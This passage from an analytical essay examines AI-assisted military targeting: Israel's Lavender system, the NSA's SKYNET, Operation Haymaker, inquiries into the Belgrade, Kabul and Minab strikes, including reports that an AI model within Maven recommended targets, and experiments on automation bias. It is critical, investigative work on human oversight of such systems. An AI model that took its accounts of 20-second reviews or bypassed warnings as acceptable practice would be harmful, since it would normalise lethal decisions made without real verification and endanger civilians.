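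The military repeated much of this in 2026 after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers for it, most of them intelligence officers. One said he had cleared strikes in hundreds of cases knowing that a family was at home. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports that the military denied that AI had ever independently selected targets or that directives had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The military also said that its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

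The military's best argument is that the witnesses may have known only part of the process. Intelligence officers work on the early stages, and other staff plan and approve the strike. An officer might remember a preliminary estimate of the civilians near a target without knowing that planners later chose a smaller bomb or waited for people to leave. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military also objected that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, so nobody can check them. However, the military had not received a copy of the film and relied partly on what a representative had seen at a public screening.

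The two accounts are partly compatible. Lavender could be a database in which one column is a score. The military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers mostly describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly tries to reconcile the accounts and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. An analyst who opens a file and confirms a male voice has arguably "examined" the target, but an independent examination would require looking for evidence of membership outside Lavender's data.

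The statement about prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. Abraham obtained the video and slides. The officer said the military had used the software in May 2021 to identify Hamas missile commanders, and stressed that people made the final decisions. So the military had a system that predicted who was a militant. The lecture does not establish that this was Lavender, or how much checking took place in 2023.

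Outside analysts have mostly agreed with the officers about the software's purpose, with caveats. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its evidence included personal data on Gaza's residents that the military had published online, apparently by mistake. But the military told the Washington Post, in an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had made its process more accurate and had reduced collateral damage. The military could support this claim by publishing the results of its checks.

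### Volume, acceptable harm and trust

The officers gave several reasons for the short reviews, often together. One officer said that in war there is no time to examine every target, that a junior militant is not worth the effort, and that one has to accept the machine's margin of error. Each of these three causes would need a different remedy.

The number of candidates does not by itself explain the 20-second checks. In earlier wars, officers had built a case by hand against each of a few dozen senior commanders. After 7 October, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, and the old procedure could not handle tens of thousands of names. But B. did dozens of these checks a day, and 50 of them take only 17 minutes. If 300 people had worked ten hours a day, they could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about two days, or an hour on each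 in 12 days. The Targets Administrative Division had hundreds of people, although they had other work to do.

The military also created much of the volume itself. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets and that officers responded by lowering the threshold. Another officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The demand may have come from the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. The law of stretched systems predicts that spare capacity will be used this way,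 but if the testimony is right, officers also lowered the standard for selecting targets to keep the strikes going.

The number of civilian deaths the military would accept was a policy choice. Two of the officers said that before the war the military accepted none when killing a low-ranking militant, and that in the first weeks of the war it accepted up to 15 or 20. B. said that the limit later dropped to five, which made it hard to attack because families were usually at home, and that the military then raised it again. If these accounts are correct, changing the limit changed the number of possible strikes while the software stayed the same. Applying the limit also depended on rough estimates of how many civilians were in a building. Just Security describes a statistical model, which divided Gaza into 620 sectors, that the military reportedly used to make these estimates.

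With such limits, better vetting would have saved fewer people than one might expect. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the military carries out 100 such strikes and is wrong about the man in ten of them. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, ten in each house plus the ten misidentified men. Perfect vetting would prevent the ten wrong strikes and save 110 people, but the other 900 would still die.

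The short checks may also reflect how a command values those lives. In Lijo's illustration, the best checking time was about 12 minutes for a 10% error rate. With its other assumptions unchanged, 20 seconds would be best only if a missed error caused about one hour of trouble instead of ten. The illustration is about office work, and the check for a male voice was not a general search for errors. Still, the comparison suggests that checking for only 20 seconds at a known 10% error rate reflects the little weight given to mistakes as well as a shortage of staff.

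The remaining cause is trust in the machine. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped when Lavender turned out to be right most of the time. B. also trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving people may judge badly, so this is a serious argument for automation. But it supports using the software as a second opinion, and in the procedure the officers described, the software's opinion was the only one. The officers knew about the 10% error rate and proceeded anyway, so this was not quite automation bias.

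Internal military data could separate the causes. If volume was the problem, reviews should have taken longer on quiet days or when more staff arrived. If trust was the problem, officers should have checked more carefully after learning of a run of mistakes. If neither made a difference, the likely cause was policy. The testimony points most strongly to policy, because on quiet days officers looked for more targets instead of spending more time on each.

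### SKYNET: a low error rate in a large population

Leaked documents about SKYNET raise the same statistical problem on a larger scale. SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) project to find al-Qaeda couriers by analysing mobile phone records from Pakistan. The Intercept published slides about it in May 2015, from the files Edward Snowden had leaked. The software scored each phone by its similarity to those of known couriers, comparing where the phones travelled, whom their owners called, and how often the owners switched them off or changed SIM cards.

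The slides give a false-alarm rate of 0.18% with the threshold set so that the software missed half of the couriers. With additional training data, the rate fell to 0.008%. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, Ars Technica, 2016) reports that the NSA had analysed the records of 55 million people. At that scale, 0.18% gives 99,000 wrong flags and 0.008% gives 4,400. The often-repeated claim of tens of thousands of wrong flags is correct for the earlier version but not for the improved one.

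By the base-rate formula, even the improved version would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. If 1,000 of the 55 million people were couriers, it would find 500 of them, and about 10% of the people it flagged would be couriers. For the earlier version, the share would be 0.5%.

If 3,700 of Lavender's names were wrong, it flagged about 0.16% of the Gazans who were not militants, nearly the same false-alarm rate as SKYNET's earlier version. Yet 90% of its names would have been right, because militants made up more than 1% of Gaza's population, while couriers were presumably very rare in Pakistan.

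The NSA's rates are also less certain than they look. According to Grothoff and Porup, the NSA tested the software on 100,000 randomly chosen people and seven known couriers. The rate of 0.008% is about eight people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.003% to 0.016%. The estimate that the software missed half of the couriers is based on only seven cases, so the true share could be almost anything from a tenth to nine tenths. Patrick Ball, a human rights statistician, told Ars Technica that if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing, its results would look much too good.

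According to one slide, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Zaidan had interviewed al-Qaeda's leaders, and a reporter who meets militants will travel and make calls much as a courier does. Another slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The analysts had evidently recognised that the phone belonged to a journalist, so they had independent information, but they seem to have interpreted it to fit their suspicion.

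The Ars Technica headline goes further than the slides, which do not show that anyone died because of a SKYNET score. Nor do they show what threshold the NSA used in practice, whether analysts looked at every flagged phone or only the top few hundred, or what other evidence they needed before nominating a person for a strike. If analysts checked only the 500 highest scores, there could be at most 500 wrong flags, whatever the false-alarm rate in the whole population.

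### Operation Haymaker: who died in the strikes

The documents on Operation Haymaker, by contrast, include death counts but little information about the checks beforehand. Haymaker was an American special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept published slides about it in October 2015 as part of *The Drone Papers*, a set of documents from an unnamed source.

In Haymaker's statistics, a "jackpot" was a strike or raid that got its intended target. Over about five months in 2012, airstrikes killed 155 people, 19 of whom were counted as jackpots. The other 136, or 88%, were not the intended targets. Between January 2012 and February 2013, airstrikes killed more than 200 people, 35 of whom were intended targets.

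The slides do not show that nearly 90% of the dead were civilians or victims of mistaken identity, although people sometimes quote the figures that way. The 136 may include fighters travelling with the target, relatives, passers-by, and people killed in strikes that missed the target altogether. The military recorded them as enemies killed in action. That label was an assumption if, as The Intercept's source said, the military applied it to unidentified dead unless evidence later emerged that they were not fighters.

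The figures also do not measure how well anyone reviewed the targets. Even with perfect identification, a strike on a commander sitting with seven other people produces one jackpot and seven other deaths. As in Gaza, that outcome depends largely on how much harm the command will accept. The published figures do not show whether software proposed any of the targets or how long anyone spent on them.

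### Weighing insiders against documents

Insiders can describe how practice differs from a directive, which official statements rarely do. B. is a fairly persuasive witness on the 20-second check because B. defended the system and said it had "proven itself". An officer who wanted only to condemn Lavender would have had a stronger motive to exaggerate.

But the officers' accounts conflict on dates. More than one said the military allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, and another said the list grew to include everyone a few weeks later. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered. The dates make a large difference to how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked, and none of the reports establishes how many it did.

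The six officers, the seven intelligence members and the 24 soldiers may include some of the same people, because Abraham and Szor had published some of their interviews in earlier articles. The three counts therefore can't be added together. The sources are anonymous, so other reporters cannot check for overlap. Fortune (2024) also could not verify the claims about Lavender when it summarised them.

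Leaked documents don't rely on memory, since people wrote them at the time, for colleagues. The writers could still have had reasons to make a project look good, and whoever leaks the documents chooses what the public sees. A slide can give an error rate to three decimal places without recording what people did with the result. For Gaza, the most useful document would be an ordinary computer log showing when each officer opened a file, what else the officer looked at, and how often the officer rejected a target.

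## Inquiries into strikes on the wrong target: Belgrade, Kabul and Minab

American forces hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021 and a primary school in Minab in 2026. In each case the weapons worked and struck where the crews aimed, but the crews were acting on a false belief about the target that several other people had already accepted.

These cases also give a rough idea of how much speed contributes to such errors. Officers prepared the Belgrade file by hand about three weeks before the strike, and in Kabul analysts watched one car for eight hours. The school in Minab was among more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day of a campaign in which they used AI.

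### Belgrade: the right address and the wrong building

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. In July, CIA director George Tenet told the House intelligence committee that the CIA had meant to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. It had nominated the embassy building as a target because it believed the directorate was inside.

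The CIA had the directorate's correct street address, but guided bombs need coordinates. In mid-April, an officer looked for the address on three maps, none of which showed the directorate or the embassy's current site. The officer then estimated a position by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, a land-navigation technique that Tenet called totally inappropriate for precision targeting. The estimated position was that of a building about 300 metres from the directorate's headquarters.

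Staff then compared the coordinates with databases of places that NATO should not hit. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but the databases still gave the old location, so the comparison found no conflict. Satellite images showed no flag or other sign of an embassy. Reviewers approved the file without checking the building's location themselves. American officials who had visited the new embassy several times could have corrected the error by phone, but nobody asked them.

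The embassy was bombed because the officer's guess at the directorate's location happened to fall on a protected building, and the list of protected buildings was separately wrong about that building. People often blame an old map, as Orenstein does in passing. A newer map might have exposed the error by showing the embassy, but the officer would still have been guessing where the directorate was.

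One intelligence officer suspected that the directorate was somewhere else and raised this with colleagues, including staff at the American task force in Naples. The officer did not know that the building was an embassy, and nobody who heard the doubt stopped the strike. A vague doubt is easy to dismiss when the file looks complete. But the directorate's headquarters was not going to move, so NATO would have lost little by leaving it off that night's list until someone had checked.

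NATO was also under pressure to find more targets. It had expected a short war, and its commander, General Wesley Clark, came to want a list of 2,000. Steven Lee Myers reported in the New York Times in 2000 that this demand helped draw in offices that did not normally choose targets. Tenet testified that this was the only target the CIA had nominated in the campaign, out of some 900 that NATO struck. If Myers is right, the demand for more targets contributed to the mistake by giving the work to inexperienced people rather than by rushing them, since three weeks was plenty of time to check one address.

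The CIA dismissed one officer in 2000 and reprimanded six others. China never accepted the explanation, and in 1999 the Observer, a British newspaper, quoted unnamed NATO sources who said the attack was deliberate. American officials denied this. Tenet's account is more believable because it is specific and embarrassing to the CIA, but it is still an agency's account of its own mistake.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching

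On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack that might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, American analysts used drones to follow a white Corolla for about eight hours. They saw men load containers into it and thought they held explosives.

The containers held water. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and its office was one of the stops the analysts had found suspicious. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children.

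The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters reconstructed what Ahmadi had done that day. In November 2021, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported that his review had found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought viewers would have noticed the child only if they had been looking for one.

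Eight hours of watching was not enough because innocent drivers can do the same things as a bomber. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of 1,000 white Corollas in the city carries a bomb. The bomber is certain to make several stops and load heavy containers, but one ordinary driver in 50 does the same that day. About 20 innocent drivers would match the description, so a matching car would have roughly a 5% chance of being the right one. Watching for longer helps only if analysts look for things a bomber would do and an aid worker would not.

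Said proposed a separate group, often called a red team, to argue against the strike while the main team prepared it. This is a good way to counter confirmation bias because someone would have had the job of looking for the child or asking who occupied the office. But a red team with the same video and intelligence reports might only have been able to say that the case was weak. It would also have needed authority to delay the launch and a way to find out about the building. That could have been difficult in Kabul because the analysts believed an attack was imminent.

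### Minab: a school in an old naval compound

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a base of the naval branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). In satellite images from 2013, the two were part of one compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Orenstein adds that the watchtowers were gone and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The school also had a website or other online presence for years.

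The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) continued to classify the building as part of the military site. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, describes systems that were not connected. The New Arab reports that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes but that they never reached the targeting database. The United States had the right information about seven years before the strike, but someone needed to copy it into the official record or connect the two systems so that anyone who opened the target file would see it.

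Staff had another chance to catch the error while preparing targets for the war. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed such warnings, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

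These warnings were about the age of the intelligence and, as far as is publicly known, did not identify the building as a school. If many records carried the same warning, a commander would have learned little from it about which records were wrong. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets had such a warning, and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each with a recent image. Checking them all would take 300 hours, or one ten-hour day for 30 analysts. Some sites would need more work, but strikes on planned targets can be delayed. Commanders could have struck the recently checked targets first and held back the rest.

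Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, then used the DIA's classification to produce coordinates. Orenstein writes that its officers reportedly did not check that the classification was current. Orenstein regards the failure as systemic, because a military lawyer who reviewed the file would have seen the same classification.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers would also have looked over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. This appears to describe the usual American procedure, so it does not establish what anyone checked in this case. A reviewer with a recent image could have noticed the playground, but one who only confirmed that the coordinates matched the file would have found nothing wrong.

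On the morning of 28 February 2026, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school while children were in class. Orenstein counts three missiles and reports that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. A summary of Bloomberg's later investigation puts the number at two. Nobody has publicly established whether American officers saw, or could have seen, the result of the first impact in time to stop another missile.

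### The death toll

The published tolls differ by as much as 26 deaths, and even the Iranian figures disagree.

| Source of the figure | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Amnesty International USA | more than 150 | 120 |

The best available figure for deaths at Minab is about 157, because the prosecutor and the UN mission agree closely. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives both sets of figures. Amnesty's figures come from Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). Earlier articles often gave higher totals, such as Orenstein's at least 165 and Klare's more than 170.

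### What happened to the inquiry

A bomb damage assessment normally has three phases. The first two cover questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. According to Cohen, staff completed the first two phases within a week and found that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third.

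Officials disagree about the reason. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and its leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing DIA assessment. The year before, the DIA had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time, but another source said they could have.

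The investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. The official attributed the delay since then to the need for a deeper examination of failures that went back years and involved many steps. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why CENTCOM restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. Cohen's sources said that commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. CENTCOM's published totals imply that its forces struck about 7,000 targets after the thirteenth day of the war.

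Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg story that the Minab report would not be published until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. It was still unpublished in early December. *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported on 6 December that there was now a lawsuit over the strike. A lawsuit could force officials to release records, but courts often let governments withhold military secrets.

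The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own conclusions in September, finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This is compatible with an outdated record, because the officers could have aimed at the building believing it was military. The mission considered it reckless not to have verified this, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

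Legal experts dispute that last step. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, while *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. Orenstein, writing before CNN reported the warnings in the target platform, thought that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A general warning that a record is old does not meet that condition, but ignoring such a warning is worse than never having received one.

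The most recent legal analysis, by Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), is in two parts. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* examines the evidence for a violation of the law of war. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published on 18 November 2026, covers American accountability.

### Old data, hurried commanders or too much AI?

According to Klare, officials first blamed the strike on "human error in wartime", telling the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's sources also blamed human error. They said the naval compound would have been a deliberate target, probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. They said people should have removed the school from the list.

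In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, citing officials involved in it. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the investigators found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds that staff had relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, since the investigators named AI as only one of several causes.

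These accounts agree that the record was wrong long before Maven used it. Their main factual disagreement is about how the school got onto the first day's target list. Semafor's sources say it came from the old list. Klare writes that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated list that had received too little human supervision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site.

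Both could be true, because Maven might have recommended a building from the old list. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Choosing 1,000 entries from an existing database is very different from finding 1,000 new targets in satellite images. If Maven only chose and ranked existing entries, it did not create the error, but its recommendation may have made the entry look recently checked. Orenstein warned in the spring that software could give an old mistake a "false aura of analytical confidence".

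General David Petraeus, a former head of CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. That is probably right, but it does not establish the cause, because a person can approve a target after studying new images or after reading a summary of an old record.

The accounts differ more in what they imply about speed.

| Sources | Main cause | Would more time have prevented the strike? |
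|---|---|---|
| Semafor | People left a wrong entry on an old list | Only if someone had used it to look at the site |
| Cohen | Commanders passed over warnings about old intelligence | Probably, if analysts had used it to act on the warnings |
| Bloomberg, as others summarise it | An old record, compressed timelines and too much reliance on AI | Probably, if analysts had done more of the work themselves |

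If the old list was the whole cause, speed had little to do with the strike. The entry had been wrong for about ten years, and another week of approvals would not have corrected it if every reviewer had consulted the same database. Similarly, three weeks of ordinary review before the strike on the embassy in Belgrade did not reveal that the coordinates were wrong.

CNN's account gives time pressure a larger role. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. The United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war, so the shortage of time was at least partly their own doing. Someone also decided to include targets that nobody had rechecked. A smaller first wave would have given analysts time to look at the school.

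If Bloomberg's sources are right, automation may have removed a check that nobody had planned. An analyst who spends hours collecting images and old reports about a site may notice a playground. If software collects them in minutes, the analyst may never see the images. Maven's first director argued that staff used to spend nearly all their time gathering data, but some of that gathering may have been useful checking. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the speed of the process was eroding people's ability to verify and cross-check.

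*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a stronger defence of the software from former officials, who say that AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that people may be unable to keep up. That fits Minab, where the software may have correctly processed a wrong record. But a command that buys software to find targets faster also has to decide how people will check those targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

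The evidence best supports a combination of these causes. The outdated record made the strike possible, and the hurry probably removed a good chance of catching the error. The evidence that AI made the difference is weaker, because the public has only the claims of unnamed officials and other outlets' summaries of what they told Bloomberg. Investigators could test this claim by publishing what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they spent on the file, and whether earlier procedures would have required a new image.

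They may not have all of that information. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official said AI had helped identify the targets, but CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* suggests that the military may not record its use of AI in individual strikes. The Vincennes investigators could check the crew's memories against computer tapes. Without a similar record from Maven, the Minab inquiry would have to rely much more on what officers remember.

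### Fewer people to object

Bloomberg's sources also named staffing cuts among the causes. Erfan describes the Pentagon's civilian-protection office as "gutted". Civilian-protection specialists advise commanders on where civilians live and work and how an attack might affect them, so they have a reason to look for a school even when the target file describes a naval building.

The Pentagon had expanded this work after Kabul. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm provided for specialists in the commands and for measures against misidentification and cognitive bias. The people whose posts were later cut might therefore have raised the kind of objection that Said wanted from a red team. But they might still have missed the school. A specialist who received the target list a day before the war might have had as little time as everyone else and started from the same database.

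The office that oversees the military's use of AI was also short of staff. In February 2026, it had filled only three of its ten posts, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The office sets policy and would not normally review individual targets, but it is hard to see how three people could have kept up with a system that had tens of thousands of users.

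### What CENTCOM changed

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information about civilian activity and requires stronger reviews of planned targets before it authorises a strike.

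These changes address the failure at Minab quite directly. Software could compare the age of a database entry with recent images and search for a school's name at the same address for every target, including those a tired reviewer would skip. Recent AI models should be good at these comparisons, and it would be a mistake to reject the tool because an earlier version may have contributed to the strike.

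Suppose 13,000 planned targets include 130 that have become civilian sites. If the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it will flag about 760 targets, 117 of them correctly. At half an hour each, analysts could check the flagged targets in 380 hours, compared with 6,500 hours for the whole list. The software would greatly reduce the danger, but it would miss 13 civilian sites. The reduction also depends on analysts checking all 760 flagged targets, even though about 85% would be false alarms. At Minab, commanders reportedly went ahead despite having warnings.

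Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases by itself. It can flag a conflict between a new image and an old entry, but a person with the authority to change the entry must decide which is right. This restriction is sensible because if the software wrongly changed a barracks to a school, or a hospital to a barracks, the error would spread to everyone who used the database. An enemy might also paint a sports field on a military site to get it removed from the target list.

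However, the restriction can leave errors uncorrected. If an analyst uses Maven to reject a target but nobody updates the database, the old entry remains available to other commands and may come up again in the next war. A place missing from the no-strike list will also stay missing. Something close to this happened at Minab after 2019, by which time an analyst had already noticed the change there. A better detector would not have helped if its finding had also stayed in a separate tool.

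The process needs a rule for what happens after a database entry is flagged. The agency that maintains the entry could have a deadline to confirm or correct it, and the target could stay off the strike list until it does. CENTCOM may have adopted such a rule as part of its stronger reviews, but the public descriptions do not mention one. The rule would delay some attacks on real military sites, but this is usually a minor drawback for a planned target that has been in a database for ten years.

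### A wider audit

The strikes in Belgrade, Kabul and Minab are unusual because outsiders could prove that something had gone wrong. China knew the building was its embassy, reporters in Kabul could interview Ahmadi's colleagues, and videos and missile fragments from Minab pointed to the United States. Without such evidence, a mistaken strike on a remote farmhouse may never lead to an inquiry.

In 2021, Azmat Khan and colleagues at The New York Times examined more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. Most concerned the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The Pentagon had judged 216 of the reports credible. Its assessors often relied on video from the aircraft and rarely spoke to survivors, so they could repeat the error that had led to the strike.

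The Pentagon's records attributed only about 4% of the credible cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower. But the gap suggests the military was missing many of its own identification errors.

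If misidentification caused about a third of the casualties in the study, even perfect vetting of targets would have left the other two thirds. In many of the other cases, the military had the right target but did not notice civilians nearby or underestimated the danger to them. The inquiries into the strikes on an embassy, an aid worker's car and a school focus on wrong targets, so readers may overestimate the share of civilian casualties that misidentification causes.

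Even the Times study describes failures better than it measures how often they occur. It began with reports of casualties, so it cannot show how many wrong targets reviewers removed before a strike or how many mistaken strikes nobody reported. It also mostly covers the period before Maven. To find out whether faster targeting raised the error rate, researchers would need comparable records from before and after.

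Inquiries into single strikes are also vulnerable to hindsight. Investigators who know that the building was a school can trace every missed chance to discover it, and the 2019 note looks like an obvious warning. But in 2019 it was one of a great many observations, and most changes at foreign military sites turn out not to matter. To judge whether the checks were reasonable, investigators would also have to examine how staff handled similar notes and warnings in ordinary records.

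## Controlled experiments on people who check machine recommendations

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count how many of the wrong ones people accept. Outsiders have no such count for Maven or the Israeli systems.

### When a usually reliable aid is wrong

The experiment closest to the work of a targeting office is the "sensor to shooter" simulation in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007). Eighteen participants looked at a map and had to choose quickly which enemy unit to attack and which artillery unit should fire. Software assisted them but was right only 60% or 80% of the time. Some versions only organised the relevant information, while others recommended what to do.

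People decided faster when the software's help was correct and less accurately when it was wrong. With the software that was right 80% of the time, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, but with the 60% software both reduced it. Wrong recommendations from the 80% software probably did more harm because people stop checking an aid that is usually right, while people who get only information still have to make the decision themselves.

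Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used the same task with 100 young adults, chosen from 795 people to compare two variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Participants had ten seconds for each decision. The software proposed a pairing of enemy and artillery unit, and clicking a button showed the distances behind the proposal. Everyone made 50 decisions without the software, then 50 with software that was always right, then 200 with software that was right 80% of the time.

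| Share of correct decisions | Low-enzyme group | High-enzyme group |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% aid, when it was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 80% aid, when it was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

When the aid was wrong, the high-enzyme group made about 40% more errors than without aid. That group's overall accuracy with the 80% aid was still 87.6%, higher than that of the people alone (82.5%) or the software alone (80%). Practice may account for some of the gain, because the unaided decisions always came first. It may also explain why the low-enzyme group did slightly better with wrong advice than with none.

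The genetic result needs replication, as the researchers wrote, and single genes have a poor record of explaining complicated behaviour. The data on how often people pressed the button to see the evidence are more useful. Almost nobody pressed it while the aid was always right. Later, when the advice was wrong, the more accurate group pressed it more than twice as often as the other group. Many people did not look at the evidence, although it was one click away. The airliner's altitude was similarly available to the Vincennes officer, on a console in front of him.

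### Does a deadline make people lean on the aid?

A reviewer with no time for a proper check might accept the machine's answer. Rice and Keller found this in 2009, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did at least as well as the aid, so relying on a machine is not always a mistake.

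Later experiments have been less encouraging. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images. One group had five seconds per image and the other had ten. For half of the images, both groups also received advice that was right 85% of the time. The five-second group answered faster but detected weapons less well. The advice did not make up for this, and on average people did worse with it than without it, probably because it was no more accurate than they were.

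Participants had to move a small window across each image to see it, which let the researchers measure how much they examined. When a bag contained no weapon, people with five seconds looked at less of it. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, also found that a deadline reduced how much people searched, as did an automated aid, in a simulated medical task where people looked for letters hidden in images. People with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

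Two more luggage experiments compared time limits of 4.5 and nine seconds and varied when the advice appeared. When the advice came first, the shorter limit hurt people's performance with or without an aid. When people inspected the image before seeing the advice, the shorter limit hurt only those working without an aid.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested a task closer to war, in which participants matched missiles to missions on a schedule that tightened towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly. People may therefore ask a machine for help more often without checking its answers less.

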